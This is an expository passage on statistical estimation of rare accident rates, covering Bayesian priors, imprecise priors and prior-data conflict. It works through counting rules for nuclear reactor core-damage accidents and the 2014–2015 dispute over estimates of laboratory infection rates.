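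Apostolakis and Mosleh (1980) conceded in their reply that the prior gave too much weight to very small rates. Comparing their results with their critics', they found that the 5th percentile rose about fivefold, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the 95th rose only from 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, which they considered a minor change for a risk analysis. This defence is fair if the upper limit is what matters. Norman Rasmussen, the study's director, had also quoted the upper limit to Congress in February 1979, a month before the Three Mile Island accident.

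Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, also objected that Apostolakis and Mosleh had used opinion to update data, when analysts normally use data to update opinion. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) answered that new evidence about rare events almost always comes as expert opinion. Reversing the roles is harmless in itself, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the two functions and their order doesn't matter. The problem was the curve they chose to represent the 310 reactor-years of data.

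### Borrowing from related groups

Records of similar plants, countries or industries can also supply a prior. In a *hierarchical model*, each group has its own rate, and these rates come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the groups together. Breitung and Maes suggest this for pipelines, so that incidents on some sections help estimate the rate for sections that have had none.

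Suppose twenty chemical plants have each run for 50 years and have had 30 accidents between them. That is an average of 1.5 per plant, or 0.03 per plant per year. If every plant had the same rate, the variance of the counts would also be about 1.5. If the observed variance is 3.0, the extra 1.5 must come from differences between the plants. Dividing that excess by 50² gives a variance of 0.0006 for the yearly rates. A gamma distribution with that variance and a mean of 0.03 has a shape of 1.5 and an exposure of 50 years, and this distribution is the prior for each plant.

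A plant with no accidents then has an estimated rate of 1.5/100, or 0.015 a year, instead of zero. A plant with six accidents has a rate of 7.5/100, or 0.075, instead of 0.12. Each estimate moves halfway to the average because the prior has the same weight as the plant's own 50-year record. If the counts had varied no more than chance would produce, every plant's estimate would have been the average, 0.03.

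This calculation treats the common distribution as known. A full hierarchical analysis also puts a prior on its shape and exposure. With only three or four groups, that prior can matter a great deal, because there is little evidence about how much rates vary. The method also assumes exchangeability. If the analyst already knows that one plant handles far more dangerous chemicals, pulling its estimate towards the average will understate the danger.

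### When the prior and the record conflict

A prior may be badly wrong, and ordinary updating won't reveal it. Suppose one historian expects a quarter of contests between rising and ruling powers to end in war, and gives that opinion the weight of 16 past contests. The record then contains 12 wars in 16 contests. Another historian expects half to end in war, with the same weight, and finds 8 wars in 16. Both end up with the same posterior, centred on 50%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 67%. The first historian should be much less confident than this interval implies. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, describe this as a general fault of priors that combine with data by simple averaging, and say it produces "a false sense of certainty".

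An analyst can check a prior by calculating how probable the record was under it. Under the first historian's prior, the probability of 12 or more wars in 16 contests was about 0.3%. When the probability is that low, the analyst should find out whether the opinion behind the prior rested on a mistake or the record contains cases of a different kind. Until then, the analyst should report the prior and the record separately.

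Walter and Coolen use a set of priors instead, so that the answer becomes less precise when the data conflict with the priors. Suppose that the historian's prior mean can be anywhere from 20% to 30%, and its weight anywhere from 4 to 16 contests. If there were 4 wars in 16 contests, as expected, the posterior mean lies between 22.5% and 27.5%. If there were 12, the range is 47.5% to 66%, almost four times as wide. The range widens only because the weight can vary. With the weight fixed at 16, it would be five percentage points wide in both cases. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) illustrates the same effect for equipment failures. Two observations that agreed with the priors narrowed the range, but two that conflicted with them left it about as wide as before.

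### Using a set of priors

A set of priors is useful even without conflict, because choosing one of several equally defensible priors makes the answer look more certain than it is. Apostolakis and Mosleh came close to this view after criticism of their work, writing that they should have presented several posterior distributions.

The statistician Peter Walley developed the idea furthest. In his example, which Bernard (2006) retells in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, someone draws six marbles from a bag of unknown contents and gets three blue, two green and one red. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next marble is red depends on how the analyst groups the colours. It is 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 2/10 if there are four colours. Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* avoids this by using every prior mean at once, with a fixed total weight s. Before any draws,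 the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 1. After x red marbles in n draws, it lies between x/(n + s) and (x + s)/(n + s). Lee calculates a range of 0.125 to 0.375 for this example with s = 2, in the documentation for a statistical software package. With the same s, 12 wars in 16 contests would give a probability of war between 0.67 and 0.78 for the next contest.

Critics say that such ranges can be too wide to use. If Walley's model also allowed every possible weight, the range would stay at 0 to 1 however many marbles were drawn. The analyst must therefore choose the weight, s, which is another prior judgement. The model also has trouble when someone may have misread a colour. Some of its priors give a probability of almost 1 to the bag containing no red marbles, and under those priors every apparent red marble can be explained as a mistake. The lower limit then stays at zero,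 however small the chance of a mistake and however long the record. To learn anything from imperfect records, the analyst has to exclude the most extreme priors.

The objection is strongest when someone has to act. Suppose a regulator will order an expensive modification if the expected rate of core damage is above 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. With one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, the 1/λ prior gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the other two give estimates above the threshold. The regulator must still decide, and either choice favors some of the priors over others. But reporting only one prior would have hidden that an equally defensible one leads to the opposite decision. It makes sense here to report the range and then justify an informative prior for the decision. If the threshold were 10⁻⁴, all three estimates would exceed it, and the regulator could order the modification despite the wide range.

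## What counts as one case: reactor core damage

After Fukushima, analysts' counts of reactor accidents worldwide ranged from three to eleven, although they used nearly the same exposure, about 14,500 reactor-years. The counts differed because the analysts disagreed about which accidents to include and how many cases to count for Fukushima, not because anyone had miscounted.

The *classification rule* determines which accidents to include. It has to specify which reactors it covers and how bad the damage must be. The *counting unit* determines how many cases each accident adds. Fukushima adds three cases if the unit is a damaged reactor, but only one if the unit is an accident.

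The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. If only level 7 accidents count, Chernobyl and Fukushima qualify. Together they damaged four reactors, so over 14,500 reactor-years the estimated rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year if each accident is one case, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ if each damaged reactor is. Lowering the threshold to level 5 adds Three Mile Island and raises the two estimates to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

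### Core damage and core melt

Siu and colleagues list several definitions of core damage that engineers have used even within American reactor regulation. In the 1987 draft of a major risk study, severe core damage began when conditions had deteriorated enough to threaten the loss of core cooling. Core melt meant that much of the fuel had melted and penetrated the steel vessel around the core. The final version, in 1990, defined core damage by water level instead. In a pressurised-water reactor, it begins when the water has fallen to the top of the fuel and nobody expects it to rise again soon. In a boiling-water reactor, the limit is two feet above the bottom of the fuel. Plant owners' own studies in the 1990s used various limits on temperature, oxidation or water level.

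Some older risk studies treated core damage and core melt as interchangeable, reasoning that operators would have little chance to step in between the two. Siu and colleagues report that at Three Mile Island, about 40 minutes passed between the first damage and the first melting, and another 80 before large amounts of fuel moved. For Fukushima, they cite computer reconstructions that suggest one to two hours between the first damage and the first movement of fuel, and two to three more before major movement in Units 1 and 3. A crew might restore cooling in that time, so the difference can matter. Much of the fuel at Three Mile Island melted but the vessel held, so the accident was core damage but not core melt as the 1987 draft uses the term. If only core melts in that sense counted as cases, the count for American light-water reactors would fall from one to zero.

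These definitions are also hard to apply to past accidents, because engineers wrote them for models of particular plants. A criterion based on water level can't be applied to a reactor cooled by gas or liquid sodium. Of the eleven damaged reactors in the longest count discussed below, five were cooled by gas or sodium. A sixth, at Chernobyl, was cooled by water but was neither of the types covered by the 1990 definition. Anyone who includes these six must decide what damage to treat as equivalent.

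### Which accidents each analyst counted

The count of eleven came from Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. According to Siu and colleagues, it covered reactors that had supplied electricity to a grid. Eleven cases in 14,400 reactor-years is one per 1,309 reactor-years. A New York Times report, excerpted in the University of Chicago's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns via NY Times* (2011), put the number of accidents at "a dozen". The twelfth was probably SL-1, a small experimental reactor in Idaho. It appears in a version of Cochran's list reprinted in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012), but the grid condition would exclude it.

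In 2012 Cochran published new data that marked some of the events as questionable. Siu and colleagues removed those, which left six cases. The five removed were the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, Chapelcross 2 in Scotland, two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France and Greifswald 5 in East Germany. Siu and colleagues give no reason for removing each event beyond the word "questionable", which could mean doubt about the facts of the accident or about whether it fitted the rule. The estimate fell by about half, to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, and little of the fall came from the extra thousand reactor-years in the new data.

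Siu and colleagues summarise another analysis from 2012, by Gallucci, which also counted six cases, but not the same six. Gallucci counted accidents rated INES level 4 or higher, which included Saint-Laurent A-2 and excluded Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. Gallucci combined these with estimates of how close American plants had come to core damage in lesser events, and gave separate rates for coastal and inland sites.

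Kaiser (2012), in *Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants*, set the threshold at level 5 and treated Fukushima as one accident, which left three cases. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) required level 7, which excluded Three Mile Island, but they counted three reactors at Fukushima, for a total of four cases. Their direct estimate was 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, which they judged too high and lowered to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Rose and Sweeting write that only two of the three Fukushima reactors were at level 7, which would reduce the count from four to three.

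Rose and Sweeting also counted four cases, but not the same four. They started from lists by the Guardian and the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool. They removed Windscale because it was a military reactor, and the Sodium Reactor Experiment, Fermi 1 and Lucens in Switzerland because they were experimental. They also removed Chalk River in Canada because its core had not melted. Their source lists did not include Saint-Laurent or Greifswald among the core melts, so the count omits both accidents even though Rose and Sweeting never decided to exclude them.

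The table shows how many cases each analyst counted from each accident.

| Accident | Cochran 2011 | Cochran 2012 | Gallucci | Lelieveld and colleagues | Rose and Sweeting | Kaiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment, 1959 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fermi 1, 1966 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Chapelcross 2, 1967 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | – |
| Saint-Laurent A-1, 1969 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
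| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Saint-Laurent A-2, 1980 | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greifswald 5, 1989 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **6** | **6** | **4** | **4** | **3** |

Only Chernobyl has the same entry in every column. Analysts can report the same total while counting differently. Rose and Sweeting's four cases are four separate accidents, while Lelieveld and colleagues' four cases come from two.

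### How far the rule moves the estimate

The next table shows each of the four totals divided by 14,500 reactor-years, with 95% Garwood intervals. Rates are in units of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

| Cases | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.43 to 6.0 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.75 to 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 1.5 to 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 7.6 | 3.8 to 13.6 | 3.6 |

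Kaiser's published interval, 0.44 to 6.2 in these units, is the Garwood interval for three events in 14,097 reactor-years. Kaiser's *Erratum to "Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents"* (2014) gives that figure as the correct exposure.

Depending on what counts as a case, the largest estimate is 3.7 times the smallest. With three cases, the uncertainty due to chance is much larger, since the upper limit of the interval is 14 times the lower. With eleven cases, the upper limit is only about 3.7 times the lower, so an analyst who reports just that interval leaves out a source of disagreement about as large as the one reported.

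Together, the four intervals run from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻³, a factor of 32. Each rule defines a different quantity, so this range is not a 95% interval for any one rate, and the region where all four intervals overlap, 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, is not a consensus. For example, the rate of level 7 accidents has to be lower than the rate of core damage of any kind, even if the two intervals overlap.

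The choice of counting rule can decide a policy argument. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is no more than one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, according to the Times report excerpted in Fuller (2011), *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*. Cochran told senators in April 2011 that the frequency of core melts had been "far greater than what the NRC considers safe" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 112-909*). The count of eleven gives a rate about eight times the goal. Kaiser's count of three gives about twice the goal, a difference that chance could explain. If the true rate had been exactly 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the probability of three or more cases worldwide would have been 18%. The probability is 6% for four or more, 0.4% for six or more, and below one in a million for eleven or more. The last three figures overstate the evidence where three of the cases come from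 one tsunami. The goal is also American, while the counts are worldwide, and the commission judges US plants by engineering calculations.

The record has since grown to more than 20,000 reactor-years, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a regularly updated page from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. If the counts have not changed since 2011, all four estimates are now more than a quarter lower than in the table, but the largest is still 3.7 times the smallest.

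### Experimental and military reactors

Cochran's longer count included two early American sodium-cooled reactors, which Rose and Sweeting excluded as experimental. Excluding them makes sense for a forecast about today's commercial fleet. The Times report noted that some of Cochran's accidents happened in reactor types that no longer operate commercially, and a utility that runs pressurised-water reactors learns little from a sodium leak or blockage in the 1960s.

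For a regulator licensing a new sodium-cooled design, however, the Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1 are among the few relevant accidents, and most of the 14,500 reactor-years come from reactors that work differently. The regulator should keep those two accidents and drop most of the reactor-years.

Including military reactors raises the count much further. WISE International, an anti-nuclear information service, cites a total of about 20 core melts in military and commercial reactors since the early 1950s. A government liable for both kinds would want this count, but it would also need the operating years of military reactors, which the 14,500 exclude. The boundary between the two kinds is not always clear. Rose and Sweeting excluded Windscale because it made material only for weapons, but they kept Chapelcross, which made both plutonium for weapons and electricity.

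### The severity threshold

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted every core meltdown, whether or not radioactive material escaped, partly for insurance reasons. The operator loses the reactor and must pay to clean it up either way, so a mild meltdown costs the operator not much less than a severe one. An insurer who covers those losses should count Three Mile Island as a full case.

Someone planning evacuations needs the rate of large releases. Three Mile Island released little radioactive material, so the relevant cases are Chernobyl and Fukushima. Counting only these two lowers the estimated rate, but it doesn't necessarily make the record look better, because the goal for releases is also stricter. The commission's goal is that no more than one core damage accident in ten should lead to a significant release, or about 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. At that rate, the probability of two or more such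 accidents in 14,500 reactor-years is about 1%. This is stronger evidence against the release goal than Kaiser's three accidents are against the core damage goal. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, similarly compared the record with engineering estimates for individual plants. Those estimates implied about 0.1 large releases over the history of nuclear power, but there had been two to four, depending on the counting unit.

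An American regulator could object that Chernobyl should not count because it had no containment building. Excluding it leaves only Fukushima, and the probability of at least one release over the same exposure is about 13%. With so few cases, excluding one can make strong evidence weak.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that a lower threshold provides more cases and a more reliable estimate, but makes the estimate less informative about major accidents. The strictest definition leaves only two cases. The two authors chose core meltdowns partly to avoid having too few cases, and partly because engineering models also estimate the rate of meltdowns. The second reason is better because it concerns what the estimate is for.

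Sovacool's much broader rule includes any event that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of property damage, which gives 99 events. With a threshold this low, the count depends on how thoroughly people report minor events. Rose and Sweeting found that 54 of the events were in the United States, although the rate in other countries implied about 15 there. They could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or the list was more complete for the United States. Incomplete reporting is less of a problem for meltdowns, which are difficult to hide in most countries.

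The measure of severity matters as well as the threshold. *Of disasters and dragon kings* compares three measures: the INES level, the amount of radiation released and the cost in dollars. Three Mile Island ranks low on radiation released, but it destroyed a nearly new reactor, which was expensive. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, a summary of related research, uses a threshold of $20 million and reports that the rate of such events fell substantially after Chernobyl. That result covers costly events in general, and the rate of core damage could have changed differently.

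### Three meltdowns from one tsunami

Rose and Sweeting counted Fukushima as one case because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. This is the right unit for estimating whether another nuclear accident will happen. Kaiser's three accidents imply an average wait of 11 years for the next one among the world's 441 reactors, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 52 years. The probability of at least one accident within ten years is then 61%. Counting five damaged reactors instead of three accidents would raise it to 79%, because the three Fukushima meltdowns would count as separate accidents.

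Escobar Rangel and Lévêque describe a forecast with this fault, published in a French newspaper in June 2011. An engineer and an economist divided four destroyed reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years. They multiplied the result by the European Union's 143 reactors and by 30 years, got 1.2, and concluded that a major accident in Europe was certain. But an expected number of 1.2 gives a 71% probability of at least one. If the forecast is about accidents, the count should be two rather than four, which lowers the probability to 46%.

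Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents is correct for estimating the chance that a particular reactor will suffer core damage. A reactor's owner wants this figure, and engineering models estimate it, since they usually analyse one reactor at a time. Rose and Sweeting's four accidents involved six reactors, three of them at Fukushima, so their record puts the average chance of a core melt at 6/14,766, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Their published figure of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ is the number of accidents per reactor-year, so comparing it with an engineering estimate for a single reactor makes the models look better than they should. The larger figure is a fair point estimate, but its Garwood interval would be too narrow because the three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent.

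The choice of counting unit has the greatest effect in a small group. Cochran also calculated a rate for boiling-water reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments, the same general types as those at Fukushima. Three cases in 1,900 reactor-years gave a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, the highest of the published estimates. Counting the three cases as one accident gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻³.

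A single site can have more than one accident. Saint-Laurent had fuel damage in 1969 and again in 1980, in different reactors and from separate causes, and a rule that allowed each site only one case would merge the two. A better rule counts each initiating cause once, and it should state how close together two failures must be to count as having the same cause.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the cases

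A 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the analyst would have used the same rule for counting cases whatever the record had contained. An analyst who already knows the totals can choose among several defensible rules and, even without being dishonest, may prefer the one that supports a particular conclusion. For example, someone who expects nuclear power to be dangerous will find the reasons for including Greifswald more convincing than a plant operator will.

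The estimate for Mark I and Mark II reactors shows how choosing a group after an accident can distort its apparent accident rate. All the group's cases come from Fukushima, so the same calculation would have given zero before March 2011. The group has about an eighth of the world's operating experience. If all reactors were equally dangerous and one had an accident, any group of this size that included it would appear to have about eight times the average rate. Cochran had an independent reason to single out these reactors, since he considered their containments poorly designed. That can justify concern about the design, but the accident that drew attention to the group cannot also give an unbiased estimate of its rate.

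Labels can also change after the fact. In May 2012, the World Nuclear Association's page listed three major accidents in civil nuclear power, according to a copy in EnergyBC's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* (2012). The current page omits Three Mile Island and lists two. The March 2022 version listed two "major" accidents and three "significant" ones. Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years give a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and two in 20,000 give 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. A reader who compared the 2012 and current pages might conclude that a decade of safe operation had halved the rate. If both pages had counted three accidents, the rate would have fallen only to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

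Analysts do not always revise in the direction that suits them. Cochran was a critic of the nuclear industry, but his 2012 data cast doubt on nearly half of his own earlier cases.

Analysts should write the rule for what counts as one case before they start counting. The rule should state the forecasting question, then specify which reactors to include, the minimum damage in measurable terms, the counting unit, and the lists of accidents to search. Someone with no stake in the total can then apply it. If the analysts considered other rules, they should also report the results under those.

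Anyone who now writes a rule for counting reactor accidents already knows about Chernobyl, but analysts can still use a rule that predates the latest accident. INES dates from about 1990, so its designers could not have shaped it around Fukushima, although analysts still chose after 2011 which levels to count. They can also check whether the same rule gives similar rates when applied at earlier dates. Siu and colleagues note that Kaiser did this for 1979, 1986 and 2011 and got similar rates. This suggests that the estimate does not depend on Fukushima alone, but an accident happened in each of those years, so each estimate comes from a moment when the rate looked unusually high.

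A forecaster can decide before any future accident whether a partial melt in a research reactor will count, and whether a flood that destroys four reactors will count as one case or four. A forecaster who changes the rule after such a flood should also recount the old accidents under the new rule.

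## Matching cases to exposure: laboratory infections

A rule that excludes some accidents must also exclude the operating time in which they could have happened. Suppose a country's reactors have run for 1,000 reactor-years and had twenty accidents, fifteen of them in an old design that accounts for half the operating time. A forecaster estimating the rate for the newer design should divide the other five accidents by 500 reactor-years, which gives 1% per reactor-year. Dividing them by 1,000 gives 0.5%, which is the correct rate multiplied by the newer design's share of the operating time. Fairley warned that choosing either the accidents or the operating time selectively can have an important effect on an accident rate.

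A dispute in the journal *mBio* in 2014 and 2015 involved this kind of mismatch. The US government had just paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Critics and supporters of the research estimated how often laboratory workers would become infected. They started from the same record, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 2,000.

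### The shared record

Officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed reports about *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates because they could severely threaten health. According to CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), laboratory workers caught 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, ten bacterial and one fungal. None was fatal or spread to anyone else. Over those seven years, an average of 292 laboratories a year handled select agents, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, and about 10,000 people a year had access to them, for a total of about 70,000 person-years.

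Four of the infections happened in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels of protective measures. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, divided the four infections by 2,044 laboratory-years and got a rate of at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. They wrote "at least" because the 2,044 laboratory-years also include levels 2 and 4, since no separate figures for level 3 were public. Dividing by level 3 laboratory-years alone would give a higher rate.

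The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, reports that 181 of the 230 registered organisations had approval for level 3 work in 2024. If the share was the same in 2004–2010, about 1,600 of the laboratory-years belong in the denominator, and the rate is 0.25%. This mismatch is probably small compared with the uncertainty due to chance. The 95% Garwood interval for four infections in 1,600 laboratory-years runs from 0.07% to 0.64%, so the true rate could be well below 0.2% despite the words "at least".

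### Fouchier's calculation

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who worked on the experiments, objected that the average rate ignored the type of pathogen and the precautions in particular laboratories. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he pointed out that none of the 11 infections was viral. He therefore put the rate for viruses at less than one infection in 2,044 laboratory-years, or one in 70,000 person-years, and then lowered it further to account for the precautions at Erasmus MC.

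| Step | Multiply by | Resulting upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | – | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per person-year |
| Equipment, training and working practices | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per person-year |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person-year |
| Antiviral treatment after a possible exposure | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per person-year |
| Ten people with access | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ per laboratory-year |

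The result is less than one infection per million years. The factors for vaccination and treatment come from published estimates that vaccination prevents about 65% of influenza infections and treatment about 80%. Fouchier thought 65% was too low for the Erasmus staff, who had high antibody levels. No measured figure existed for the equipment and training, so Fouchier assumed they reduced the risk at least tenfold.

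### No viral infections

Lipsitch and Inglesby answered in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that Fouchier's first step was wrong because he had removed the bacterial infections from the numerator but kept the bacterial laboratory-years in the denominator. They added that he had used 1/N as the upper limit after zero events, when the 95% limit is 3/N.

Correcting only the second mistake raises the limit from 0.05% to 0.15% per laboratory-year. Correcting the first requires the number of laboratory-years spent on viruses, which nobody had published. If viruses accounted for half of the total laboratory-years, the limit is 0.29%, and if they accounted for a quarter, it is 0.59%. If they accounted for less than three-quarters, the limit is above 0.2%, and the lack of viral infections cannot rule out Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

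Viruses probably accounted for much less than that. In 2024 the six agents that organisations most often registered with the CDC were all bacteria, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The two most common agents registered with the Department of Agriculture were viruses, but it was the lead agency for only 37 of the 230 organisations.

Fouchier could still be right that virus laboratories have fewer infections. If a quarter of the exposure involved viruses and the risk was the same for all pathogens, the chance that none of the 11 infections would be viral was about 4%. If only a tenth of the exposure involved viruses, the chance was 31%. The record might therefore be evidence of a lower viral rate, but nobody can tell without knowing how much of the exposure involved viruses.

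Lipsitch and Inglesby knew of no evidence that bacteriology laboratories at level 3 were more accident-prone than virology laboratories. They also mentioned infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan. Those cases show that such accidents happen, but the matching rule applies here too, and we can't estimate a rate from them without the corresponding laboratory-years.

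### The assumed reductions

The three reductions for precautions multiply to 0.007, which lowers the estimate about 140-fold. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the tenfold reduction "arbitrary", but they agreed that some reduction was justified. They had also listed safer laboratories among the reasons their own figure might be too high. Fouchier had already said that the tenfold factor was an assumption, and he later agreed that it needed further analysis.

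The reductions for vaccination and treatment must also be matched to the conditions behind the starting rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that for many of the pathogens in the American record, workers already received vaccines and prompt treatment. If so, the starting rate already includes much of the benefit, and reducing the rate again for these measures counts that benefit twice. They added that some influenza subtypes had no licensed vaccine. Fouchier accepted this second point but expected it to raise the risk only modestly.

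Multiplying the factors also assumes that every infection has to get past every precaution. In three incidents at the CDC, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that precautions in the original laboratory cannot protect people who receive such material elsewhere. Fouchier replied that the incidents had caused no infections, which is a good reason to leave them out of the count. They are still relevant to the size of the reduction, because if just 5% of infections would bypass all the precautions, the total reduction is less than 20-fold.

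With the correct zero-event limit and no assumed reductions, the 70,000 person-years give a ten-person laboratory an upper limit of about one infection per 2,300 years. Even this limit is too favourable, because the person-years still include people who worked with bacteria.

### Laboratories, people and hours

A "laboratory" in the figure of 2,044 is a registered organisation, such as a university, that can contain many individual laboratories. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* gives the number of laboratories registered through the CDC in 2010 as 1,495, about five times the average of 292 organisations. Dividing by individual laboratories would lower the rate from 0.2% to about 0.04% a year. The average organisation had 34 people with access, so dividing by people would give a laboratory of ten a rate of about 0.06%. Lipsitch and Inglesby's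 0.2% is therefore too high for a laboratory of Fouchier's size, even before any allowance for precautions.

Counting hours of work gives a much higher estimate than counting people with access. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a second record, in which the level 3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 working hours between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 317 full-time years, so the rate is about 1% per full-time year. This is about 165 times the rate of 0.006% per person with access in the CDC record.

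Chance cannot explain this difference. The 95% interval is 0.2% to 2.8% for the institute's record and 0.002% to 0.015% for the CDC's. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the institute's figure because people with access to select agents vary greatly in how much time they spend in the laboratory. For laboratory time to explain the whole difference, the average person with access would have to spend only about 12 hours a year there. Some of the difference must have other causes, perhaps the pathogens, the level 2 workers in the CDC's denominator or the age of the institute's record. Fouchier favoured the CDC's data because they were more likely than older studies to reflect current safety practices.

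### Thirty laboratories for ten years

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, asked what "once every million years" meant. At a rate of one in a million per year, the probability of at least one infection within a million years is 63%. Klotz thought the total risk from all the laboratories doing this research was more useful than the elapsed time. If each of 30 laboratories has a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, the probability of at least one infection in ten years is 45%. It is 6% if the annual chance is 0.02%, Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous precautions, and 0.03% with Fouchier's figure. These percentages are better read as probabilities of an infection. Klotz described the events as escapes into the community, but none of the 11 infections in the CDC record spread to anyone else.

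Fouchier objected in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* that only "just over a handful" of laboratories had done such work, all with rigorous precautions. With six laboratories instead of 30, the 45% falls to 11%. A later count of 14 laboratories in 2017, cited in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, gives 24%. Fouchier's objection was reasonable, but the number of laboratories changes the result much less than the choice of p does.

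### Later records

Official figures for four later years include two illnesses. Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs* reproduces the 2018 figures of 193 reports of a release and no illnesses. A "release" here includes any exposure of a worker. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Report to Congress* (2021) gives 158 reports and one illness for 2020. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded 215 reports and one illness in 2023, and 273 reports and no illnesses in 2024.

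About 8,600 people had access in 2023 and 8,900 in 2024. If the numbers were similar in 2018 and 2020, the four years contain about 35,000 person-years, and the rate is 0.6 illnesses per 10,000 person-years. The rate for 2004–2010 was higher, at 1.6 infections per 10,000, but this is only weak evidence of improvement. If the rate had stayed the same, there would still be a 14% chance that two or fewer of the 13 cases fell in the later period. The later figures also count illnesses, so they may leave out infections without symptoms.

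The older rate may have a mismatch too. CIDRAP reports that CDC officials gave 1.6 per 10,000 as the rate for authorised workers in registered facilities, which equals all 11 infections divided by 70,000 person-years. But about half of the incident reports came from unregistered laboratories, whose staff are not in the denominator. If three of the infections happened there, for example, the rate for registered facilities would be 1.1 per 10,000.

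Dividing by the number of release reports would be a worse choice, because more reports of harmless incidents lower the ratio even if the work is no safer. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) gives 639 release reports for 2004–2010, so about one in 58 involved an infection. In the four later years, the ratio was one in 420. But the number of incident reports had already grown from 16 in the first year to 269 in 2010, which the CDC officials attributed mainly to better awareness of the reporting rules.

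### Relevance and sample size

Fouchier wanted a rate for laboratories like the one at Erasmus MC, while Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted enough cases to calculate a rate. The table shows why it is hard to have both. Its figures are based on the assumption that viruses made up a quarter of level 3 work. The last row is based on Fouchier's statement that a decade of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, and on the assumption that six laboratories worked throughout that decade. The upper limits are one-sided.

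| Class of work | Infections | Laboratory-years | Estimated rate | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All select agents | 11 | 2,044 | 0.54% | 0.89% |
| Level 3 | 4 | about 1,600 | 0.25% | 0.57% |
| Level 3, viruses only | 0 | about 400 | 0 | 0.75% |
| Influenza transmission studies | 0 | about 60 | 0 | 5% |

Each row resembles Fouchier's laboratory more closely than the row above. Restricting the record to level 3 lowers the upper limit. Restricting it further to viruses removes the remaining four infections, but it also removes three-quarters of the exposure, so the limit rises. The record for influenza transmission studies also has no infections, but its exposure is even smaller, so the limit is much higher. This most relevant record is compatible with a rate as high as one infection every 20 laboratory-years, although neither side believed the rate was that high.

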